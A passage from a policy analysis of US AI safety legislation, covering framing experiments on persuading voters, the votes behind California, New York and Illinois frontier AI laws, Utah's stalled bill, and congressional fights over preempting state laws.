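Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from their sample sizes. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a study in which people's views shifted by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points after a chatbot presented arguments against them. Reliably detecting a three-point change on a yes-or-no question requires roughly 4,400 people for each version of a message. Feinberg and Willer had about 100. A study that small will usually miss a modest effect and will tend to overstate any it finds. Journals also publish fewer studies that find no effect, as Bernauer and McGrath note, so the published record probably makes reframing look more effective than it is.

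The effect of framing also depends on how familiar the issue is. Most Americans in the climate experiments of the 2010s had already heard years of argument about climate change, so reading one more paragraph could do little to change their views. Fewer people have firm views on AI law, so arguments about it may have more effect now than after a long public fight. This is a reason to be careful about applying the climate results directly to AI.

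Most experiments also give people only one side. In 2004 the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people, for example, whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. People who heard only about free speech were more supportive than people who heard only about the risk of violence. Those who heard both arguments tended to answer according to the values they already held. In a real debate over AI, a voter who hears that testing protects children will also hear that it helps China.

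Some arguments for regulation persuade people even when they also hear the arguments against it. The University of Maryland gave people arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the warning that enemies who kept such weapons could gain an advantage. Afterwards 74% supported the treaty, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Support had been 81% in 2024. Because everyone saw both sides, the survey can't show how much the opposing arguments reduced support.

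The effect of an argument also depends on how far apart people think the parties are. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus found in 2013 that people usually sided with the stronger argument when they believed the parties were close together, but followed their own party, even if its argument was weaker, when they believed the parties were far apart. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand told people only where one leader stood, without the talking points that partisan media would add. Their result may therefore apply better to AI policy today than to AI policy after a bitter party-line vote.

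### The frames now in use

No experiment has compared all the main arguments for AI safety rules. The table below combines the surveys and message tests with judgments about which groups would object.

| Frame | Whom it attracts | Whom it may repel | Rules it supports most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Parents, religious conservatives, many Democrats | Civil liberties groups that dislike age checks | Chatbot design rules, age limits, liability |
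| National security | Republicans, defense hawks in both parties | People who fear secrecy or an arms race | Chip export controls, security at AI labs, weapons-related tests |
| Jobs | Workers, unions, Democrats | Employers, free-market Republicans | Retraining, layoff notices, taxes on automation |
| Distrust of large technology companies | Populists in both parties | Pro-business legislators | Liability, antitrust action, outside audits |
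| Human dignity | Religious voters, many liberals | People who see AI as an ordinary tool | Limits on AI companions and automated decisions |
| Bias | Democrats, civil rights groups | Most Republican legislators | Bias audits |
| Extinction | People already worried about advanced AI | People who think it is science fiction or company hype | Safety frameworks, testing, incident reports, a pause |

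The arguments with the widest appeal tend to support the rules least relevant to catastrophic risk. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, arguments about children and jobs did best, but people with those worries want safer chatbots or a secure income. They have no particular reason to care whether a developer publishes a plan for dealing with bioweapons. The argument about extinction, which directly supports requiring such a plan, did worst.

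Jobs are also a more partisan subject than they first appear. In early 2026, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were less willing than Democratic officials to support retraining or taxes on companies' use of robots. Democrats and Republicans differ less in their belief that AI poses an extreme danger. In a survey described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity.

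Sponsors most often suggest the national security argument for Republicans, but it can backfire. Conservatives in the focus groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips and using them against the United States, which helps the case for export controls. But some conservative men also worried that American rules would restrain only Americans. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which is much harder to get than a national law. National security is not an especially strong argument among voters in general either. In the AI Policy Institute survey, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question, and it was lowest for security testing of the most capable models.

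Hostility to technology companies has the clearest appeal to populist Republicans. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agreed more with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in both speaker and argument, so some voters may have agreed with the speaker they trusted more. The seven-country study found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Arguing against technology companies also invites the charge of regulatory capture, and Republican opinion of AI is improving. Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

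The human dignity argument seems to be the closest AI equivalent to the purity argument that Feinberg and Willer tested, since both are about degradation. In the focus groups, the claim that AI is "dehumanizing" did well with both sides but slightly better with liberals, whereas conservatives should have liked it most if it worked like the purity argument. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that advocates should test a conservative-sounding argument on conservatives before relying on it.

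Bias is the issue most likely to divide the parties. Republican local officials were significantly less supportive than Democrats of bias audits for hiring software and of rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". That phrase combines safety with fairness, so it is unclear which one they objected to. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) predicted that Republicans would accept AI content moderation for safety more readily than moderation to reduce bias. Sponsors who want Republican votes for a law on catastrophic risk would be sensible to leave bias to another bill, although they could lose the support of some civil rights groups.

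### Winning votes for a different law

Suppose a senator hears from hundreds of parents after a teenager's suicide involving a chatbot. She can vote for a bill that requires age checks and bans romantic conversations with minors. The bill answers the parents' complaint and lets her tell voters she has acted on AI, but it places no new duties on a frontier developer whose model could help someone build a weapon. After voting for it, she has less reason to support a second AI bill, unless the parents ask for those duties too.

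The other popular arguments can also lead legislators to support laws other than the one the campaign set out to pass. A legislator persuaded by the China argument can vote for export controls and against safety testing, reasoning that both votes keep America ahead. One persuaded that technology companies have too much power might prefer to break them up or make it easier to sue them. These may be good laws, and a liability law could also make developers more careful about catastrophic risks.

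Sponsors can try to prevent this by putting several subjects in one bill. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* cites a growing body of research suggesting that people accept costly measures more readily when a package also compensates them. An AI bill could combine incident reports with protections for children, or give Republicans a federal limit on how strict state rules can be. But each addition brings its own opponents. One of the six policies at the end of the script that Engagious recommends would give citizens more say over data centers. That would probably attract votes where people are fighting a data center, but it would also draw the bill into disputes over energy and land.

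It is safer to use a popular argument only for requirements it supports. Child safety is a reason to require incident reports, since these can cover cases in which a model harms a child. Testing whether models help people make biological weapons is plainly a security measure. The conservatives in the focus groups were suspicious of "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted specific rules, so describing the requirement may work better than looking for a cleverer argument.

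### From opinion to passage

A successful message test is several steps away from a new law. The table sets out the steps and the experimental support for each.

| Step | Support from experiments |
|---|---|
| A message makes people more favorable to AI rules | Some, including on AI |
| The change lasts and survives the opponents' reply | Limited, and from other issues |
| People care enough to vote or contact a legislator because of it | None found for AI safety laws |
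| Legislators learn what voters think and change their votes | Some, from other issues |
| They support the intended bill and not an easier one | None found |
| The bill gets past committees, a filibuster and the president | None |

Most of the experiments above measured opinions soon after people had read a message, while a federal bill can take years. Most public support for AI rules is probably lost at the third step. Most voters in both parties already want more regulation, but few rank AI among their main concerns. Raising Republican support from 53% to 56% would give a Republican senator little new reason to act. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point, citing research that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide policy.

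There is better evidence that legislators respond to public opinion once they know about it. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents on a state spending proposal and sent randomly chosen legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators became more likely than their colleagues to vote as their constituents wanted. But the proposal was about spending, and no president of the legislators' own party opposed it. Party votes also influence the public. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* describes research by Hill and Huber showing that people move toward their party's position when they learn how its members voted in Congress. A party-line defeat could therefore undo some of the public support that a good message had gained.

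Researchers cannot randomize whether a president signs a bill, so they will always need other kinds of evidence about that last step. Democrats will have 56 seats in the next Senate and will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Researchers could test arguments on state legislators or congressional staff, who are closer to those senators than ordinary voters are. For now, the most encouraging evidence about legislators comes from cases such as Idaho, where a bill's sponsor switched from an argument about bias to one about transparency. He also changed the bill, so it is unclear whether the new argument or the new text won the votes.

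## Which states have passed AI safety laws, and with whose votes

Between August 2024 and May 2026, state legislatures sent their governors four bills that would put duties on frontier AI developers, and the governors signed three. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states involved (California, New York and Illinois). But most Republicans in New York's Senate and in both Illinois chambers also voted yes.

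| Bill | Main duties | Status | Final votes | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Reasonable care to prevent severe harm, no release at unreasonable risk, ability to shut a model down, yearly audits | Vetoed September 2024 | Assembly 48–16 | At least 14 of 62 Assembly Democrats did not vote for it |
| SB 53, California | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | 55 of 60 Assembly Democrats and 4 of 20 Assembly Republicans in favor |
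| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety framework, incident reports, registration | Takes effect January 2027 | Assembly 119–22, Senate 58–1 | At least 16 of 47 Assembly Republicans and 17 of 22 Senate Republicans in favor |
| SB 315, Illinois | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection, yearly audits | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | House 110–0, Senate 52–5 | At least 32 of 40 House Republicans and 12 of 19 Senate Republicans in favor |

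The party split for SB 53 comes from the named roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). The New York and Illinois figures are minimums that assume every Democrat voted yes. For example, the Illinois House has 78 Democrats, so at least 32 of the 110 yes votes reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) came from Republicans.

New York's and Illinois's laws had substantial votes from both parties. California's SB 53 did not, though it wasn't a party-line vote. Of the 20 Assembly Republicans, four voted yes, seven voted no and nine didn't vote. A California bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, however many members vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, but it is harder for an opponent to use in a campaign.

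Early reports and tracking sites can misrepresent these votes. Fortune (2024) reported that SB 1047 had passed the Assembly 41–9, but the official count is 48–16 because members can add their votes later that day if the result stays the same. LegiScan labels SB 53 a "Partisan Bill" (*CA SB53*) and the Illinois bill "Broadly Bipartisan" (*IL SB0315*), but these labels describe a bill's sponsors and may not reflect who voted for it.

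### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent harms above $500 million. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish a safety plan, follow it, tell the truth about it and report incidents on time. Suppose a model helps attackers shut down part of an electricity grid, causing $600 million in damage. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether the developer's precautions were good enough. Under SB 53, the attorney general can enforce those requirements, but a developer that met them has complied, even if a more careful one would have prevented the attack.

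The maximum fines also shrank. For a violation that led to serious harm, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the first fine could have reached $20 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 also drops the requirement that companies be able to shut a model down, and gives them 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours.

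In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost, when a smaller model used in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. He later signed SB 53, which kept a size threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This suggests that he objected more to SB 1047's duties than to its threshold, or at least that he could accept the threshold once the duties were lighter.

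After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier models. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the Democratic senator who wrote both bills, told a committee that he put parts of the report into SB 53 and then accepted further amendments after talks with Newsom's administration and others, according to a CalMatters transcript of the hearing.

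SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. In the spring of 2025 it protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lists all ten Republican senators among the yes votes. In July Wiener added requirements for safety plans and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), independent audits starting in 2030. The audits were gone by September. Even so, the final Senate vote was 29–8, close to the chamber's division of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans.

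News stories that cite the 37–0 vote as proof of bipartisan support for California's safety law are therefore citing a vote on a different bill. Most of the Republican senators who supported whistleblower protections in May probably voted against the duties on developers in September or did not vote. But in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Republican vice chair, Diane Dixon, voted for the bill on September 11, while one Republican colleague voted against it and two did not vote (*Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025).

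### Which opponents changed sides

Among the large developers, Anthropic moved furthest toward support. In the summer of 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. It endorsed SB 53 a year later, shortly before the final votes.

OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047. Neither endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but both spoke fairly favorably of it after Newsom signed it. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed SB 1047, which made it somewhat easier for Assembly Democrats to withhold their votes. They had less reason to do so in 2025, and no Assembly Democrat voted against SB 53.

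By 2026 part of the industry wanted more states to pass the same law. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported that Illinois legislators were trying to create a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says the Illinois bill's sponsors negotiated amendments with Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans. If so, Republicans helped shape the bill before voting on it, which might explain some of their support.

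Companies have a practical reason to prefer state laws that copy one another, because they can use nearly the same safety framework in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, so Chicago cannot add its own rules. The only large new cost in the Illinois bill is a yearly audit, and the bill passed with it included.

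The companies changed their position partly because the legislators made concessions. The companies came to accept a law that requires them to publish and follow their own plans, but there is no sign that they would now accept SB 1047's duty of care.

### How much the Republican votes reveal

New York's Republicans voted for a stricter bill than the one that became law. The version passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated an amendment that removed the ban, cut those fines by 90%, and brought the law close to California's.

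PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists two Republican cosponsors for the original bill, Anthony Palumbo and George Borrello. The tracker's vote totals imply that only one senator voted against the bill on the floor. The bill's release ban does not seem to have turned New York's Senate Republicans against it.

Even so, the Republican votes in New York and Illinois are weak evidence of commitment, because Democrats could have passed both bills alone. A Republican who voted no could not have stopped either bill and might have had to explain the vote after an AI accident. Some New York legislators may also have expected Hochul to soften the text. Republicans would show commitment more clearly by bringing up and passing a safety bill in a chamber they control.

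By May 2026, when Illinois voted, Trump had signed an order aimed at state AI laws, and his staff had publicly attacked a frontier AI bill in Utah. Illinois Republicans had a clear signal of the president's position, yet none in the House voted no, and at most five did in the Senate. Republican support was higher than in California eight months earlier. So few roll calls can't establish a trend, but if the subject were steadily becoming more partisan, one would expect Republican support to have fallen.

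### What Texas, Utah and Florida chose to regulate

Republican-led states have regulated AI too, but mostly in other areas. In June 2025 Texas enacted the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect in January 2026. Its Republican author, Giovanni Capriglione, had first drafted a broader bill with duties for anyone using AI in important decisions. The version that passed forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce sexual images of children. State agencies may not use AI to give citizens a social score, and they must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

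TRAIGA is almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk because it requires intent. A developer that carelessly released a model capable of helping with a nerve agent would not have broken the rule, because it did not intend anyone to use the model that way. The law does not require a safety framework or incident reports. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, and the fine for one that can't be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000.

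Utah acted earlier than most states. A 2024 law required businesses to tell customers, if asked, that they are talking to a machine, and created a state office for AI policy. In 2025 legislators added rules for mental health chatbots, including limits on selling what users tell them, and passed a law against using AI to imitate people without their consent.

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an AI Bill of Rights in December 2025 and insisted that states could make their own rules despite Trump's order. The law firm Mintz (2026) counted more than a dozen provisions in the proposal, covering consumer protection, child safety and developer accountability. Florida has not enacted a frontier AI law.

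These states legislated on harms with an identifiable victim, such as a child, a patient or someone whose face appears in a fake video. Their Republican legislators are willing to restrict technology companies, but a frontier safety law would impose duties on a few companies, based mainly in California, to prevent a disaster that has not happened yet.

### Utah's frontier bill and the White House

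Utah came closest to being the exception. In January 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286. Its Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, was also a Republican. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and it would have protected whistleblowers. News From The States reported that a House committee supported the bill unanimously.

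On February 12 the White House sent a one-sentence memo to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) says the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill, calls it "unfixable" and says it conflicts with the administration's AI agenda. The memo doesn't say which provisions the White House objected to, so the sponsors didn't know what to amend. Axios obtained the memo, and its *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill.

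Supporters of HB 286 fought back in public. Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) describes digital billboards in Salt Lake City aimed at Trump's AI adviser, who had criticized the California law that the bill resembled. An opinion article in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), pointed out that the bill created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue. But Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader of the Utah House, moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside, and Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that it never got a final vote.

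Without a floor vote, it is unclear how many Utah Republicans would have sided with the White House. The committee's unanimous vote suggests that the bill had a fair chance of passing. The memo is the most obvious reason it stalled, though House leaders, who could stop it quietly because they controlled the schedule, may have had other objections. Republicans in New York and Illinois didn't control the schedule, so the White House had little reason to press them.

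The bill failed despite its child protection plans. Those plans do seem to have brought allies, including groups that campaign for children, but the White House opposed the whole bill. A separate bill on companion chatbots and two on sexual deepfakes continued to advance, according to News From The States. Legislators could therefore support other measures to protect children without fighting the president.

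### Colorado's retreat

An AI law can be revised even in a state that Democrats control. In May 2024 Colorado passed the country's first broad AI act, which covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers of these systems, and the businesses and agencies that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act but urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

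Colorado legislators struggled to agree on how to revise the state's AI act. Its main sponsor, Democratic Senator Robert Rodriguez, introduced a revision in 2025. The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) records two committee votes on the bill on May 5. A Republican's motion failed, with three Republicans for it and four Democrats against. Rodriguez's motion then passed 5–2, and the bill went no further. In a special session that August, legislators gave up on a compromise and moved the act's start date to June 30, 2026, to allow more time for a rewrite.

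The comparison with Colorado's act, which is not a frontier safety law, mainly shows that it matters who has to comply. SB 53's heavier duties fall on a handful of very large companies. Colorado's duties applied to hospitals, banks, schools and small employers in every legislator's district, many of which had only bought the software. Democratic legislators might find complaints from a local hospital harder to ignore than complaints from Meta.

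New York's legislature also treated bias and catastrophic risk differently. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* describes a bill against discrimination by "high-risk" AI that would have required regular independent audits. It passed the state Senate on June 12, 2025, the same day as the RAISE Act, but never reached the Assembly floor. Democrats controlled both chambers and sent only the RAISE Act, the catastrophic risk bill, to the governor. In both states, bias proved harder to legislate on than catastrophic risk, though it may be the more familiar Democratic cause.

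### Whether a frontier law needs unified Democratic control

All three states that have passed frontier AI safety laws did so under unified Democratic control. Three states may be too few to prove that party control was the reason, and California and New York might have acted first because they are large and have many AI companies. The six most populous states allow a rough check on the size explanation. Democrats had unified control in California, New York and Illinois, which all passed a frontier law. Texas and Florida, where Republicans had unified control, and Pennsylvania, where the parties shared power, did not pass one.

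Democratic control is far from sufficient, though. Democrats had unified control of 16 states in 2026, and 13 of those, including Colorado, had no frontier law by the end of the year. A sponsor, a willing governor and companies that could accept the text also seem to have mattered, and the veto of SB 1047 shows what can happen when one of these is missing.

Republican control does not seem to rule out such a law either. The Utah bill had Republican sponsors in both chambers and unanimous committee support, and in Michigan, where the parties shared power, the Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced a frontier safety bill in 2025. No Republican legislature has yet passed such a law against the wishes of a Republican president. Utah's experience suggests that at least one Republican state might act fairly quickly if a president dropped that opposition.

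Party control of a state has so far predicted whether a frontier law passes, but it has predicted poorly how individual Republicans vote once a bill reaches the floor. The most likely reason is that the majority's leaders choose which bills get a vote, and they deal with national donors and the White House more than ordinary members do. This is mildly encouraging for Congress, because Democrats will decide from January which bills reach the floor. But they would need four Republican senators to cast deciding votes, which no Republican in New York or Illinois had to do.

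### Whether state laws now spread along party lines

Political scientists call the spread of laws from one state to others policy diffusion. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied it using more than 700 state policies going back to 1950. They found that from 1950 to 2000 a state was most likely to follow its neighbors in adopting a policy, but since 2000 it has been most likely to follow states with the same partisan leaning. They also found that large and rich states were only slightly more likely to invent new policies.

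The three frontier laws fit the newer pattern, since California, New York and Illinois are far apart but all run by Democrats. Capitol News Illinois reported that Illinois legislators openly modeled SB 315 on the laws in New York and California, hoping to build the national standard that Congress had not supplied.

DellaVigna and Kim's result is an average over hundreds of policies, including ones on abortion and guns, where the parties' voters disagree far more than they do about AI. A law that most voters in both parties support might spread more widely. With their method, it is also hard to tell whether states deliberately copy political allies or similar states reach the same conclusion independently. The difference matters for AI because a Republican state that merely avoids copying California might still accept the same duties if the model bill came from Utah.

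In a 2024 study of state AI bills and the votes on them, Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues found that Democrats and more liberal legislators were more likely to support bills with consumer protections. Economic conditions, such as unemployment and inflation, were also related to which states adopted AI laws. Most of the bills came before anyone had proposed a frontier safety law, and the votes on such laws in New York and Illinois were much less divided than the study would suggest. That could be because frontier laws regulate a few distant companies and leave most local businesses alone. Adding broad consumer protections to a frontier bill might bring back the usual division.

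The two studies suggest somewhat different next adopters. DellaVigna and Kim's evidence suggests the most likely are other states under Democratic control, such as Washington, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, regardless of location. The older geographic pattern would instead favor neighbors of the first three adopters, including Indiana and Missouri, which both border Illinois and have unified Republican control. A frontier AI law in either state would be strong evidence against the partisan account.

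Parinandi and colleagues' study suggests that Republican support in each legislature will depend on what the bill contains, and that a weak economy could affect whether a state acts at all. In a state that Democrats control, a bill could pass without most Republicans' votes. In Utah, where the legislature meets again in January, Republicans would have to supply nearly all the votes, and their leaders would have to let the bill reach the floor.

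## Why Congress has not passed an AI safety law

Members of both parties have proposed federal rules for frontier developers, but no such bill has become law. The recurring dispute is over preemption. Republican leaders mostly want a national law that replaces state laws, while many Democrats refuse to give up state laws for a federal one they consider weak. Each side has had enough votes or enough control of the schedule to stop the other.

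### The 99 to 1 vote

The budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that this moratorium covered nearly everything a modern computer can do, from facial recognition to financial risk models. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium.

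Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the moratorium on state AI laws by bargaining with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for laws on child safety and personal likeness. But the new text also blocked any state law that put an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems, and Public Citizen argued that this made the exceptions meaningless. Blackburn dropped the deal a day later and moved to strike the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

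This vote shows broad agreement that Congress should not cancel state AI laws without replacing them. People often cite it as proof that the Senate agrees about AI, but it is weak evidence of agreement on safety rules, because the amendment only deleted a passage from a bill and gave developers no new duties. A senator who thought catastrophic risk was science fiction could vote for the amendment out of respect for states' rights, and a senator who wanted government licenses for every large model could vote for it too.

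Even on state authority, the 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium did not all agree. Cruz voted to strike his own provision but kept looking for ways to override state laws. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the moratorium was going to lose, and its remaining supporters had little to gain from voting for it. House Republican leaders tried to revive the idea in the annual defense bill that autumn, but that effort also failed.

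### Executive orders in place of a law

President Donald Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national standard that would override state laws, except those on child safety, data center construction and state government purchasing.

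New York and Illinois enacted their safety laws despite the order. It probably had more influence in Republican states, where legislators had a reason to avoid a fight with the president, as Utah's did in February.

The administration's view of the risks changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes how officials who had dismissed such concerns began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. At the start of June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models for offensive cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order explicitly does not require licensing.

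Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress wrote for goods and technology going abroad, to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic restored access on July 1. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

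Within ten days of issuing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration pulled a model off the market, a step no state law allows. This weakens the common explanation that Congress hasn't passed a law because Republicans in Washington don't take the danger seriously. Bullock accepts that the decision may have been justified but objects that officials had doubtful legal authority and gave the company no due process. The episode gave both parties a new reason to legislate, but it also gave the White House a reason not to seek a law, since it had found a way to act alone.

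### The competing bills

Four proposals had emerged by September 2026. All have sponsors from both parties, but they differ in how they would affect state law.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Senate, 2025 | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Developers take part in an Energy Department program that tests advanced models | None |
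| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) and two more members from each party | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | Blocks laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, House, July 2026 | The same six | As above, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Blocks state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
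| Senate draft, under negotiation in September 2026 | Ted Cruz (R), John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Duty to design models to prevent catastrophes, government power to block some releases | Overrides state AI laws |

Hawley describes his bill as a way to formalize the testing the administration already does. He told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that he was glad of the informal testing but wanted "a little more process around it". The bill leaves state law in place, which avoids the preemption fight and makes the bill easier for Democrats to support. But it offers nothing to Republicans whose main aim is a single national standard.

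The Great American AI Act was the first serious attempt to trade federal AI safety rules for preemption of state law. Bullock writes that Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before the Mythos announcement persuaded Trahan. The 269-page draft copied parts of California's law almost word for word. It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, $100 million a year and the power to write rules. Bullock calls it the best federal framework yet proposed, but would rather see it fail than pass as written because of its preemption of state law.

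Almost nobody else was satisfied with the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". According to Roll Call, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts before Trahan had released the text.

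The sponsors spent seven weeks rewriting the draft and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in late July. The bill sorts companies into tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and have revenues above $50 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor each year. The largest companies, with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, must also pay a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

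The bill's duty on the largest companies goes further than any law a state has enacted. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company kept its own promises, while the federal reviewer would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with a weak plan could therefore fail even if it followed the plan. The bill is also stricter in smaller ways. It would count the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if no one was hurt, and it would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

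If a reviewer found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. The bill would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, apparently to prevent episodes like the one in June. An administration could perhaps get around this limit by citing some other danger.

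The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, a weakness that has attracted less attention than preemption. Congress would have to amend the law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power, and states might not be able to regulate those models in the meantime.

After the election, Trahan issued another revision in November. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that has not become law by January 3 dies with this Congress, so an outline released this late is in effect a proposal for the next one.

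### The case for replacing state laws

Supporters of preemption argue that dozens of different state rules would cost developers money without making anyone safer. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argues in a draft statute that a "patchwork" of state rules on how companies design, train and test models burdens interstate commerce and especially harms startups and open-source developers. He would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

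The burden of complying with separate state laws looks small so far, because the three safety laws are nearly alike and exempt startups from most of their requirements. It is more reasonable to worry that future laws will conflict. For example, a company could not comply with both laws if one state required it to publish test results that another required it to keep secret.

A better argument for a federal law is that the federal government can do things states can't. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois will require audits, but developers choose and pay their auditors, who may compete to be the most lenient. A federal agency could set minimum standards for frameworks and revoke the licenses of lax auditors. Congress could make these rules a minimum,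 though, so the argument doesn't require overriding any state law.

### The case for keeping them

State laws are the only general AI safety rules in force in the United States. In a September 16 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The coalition wanted binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent testing, and a federal floor that states could exceed.

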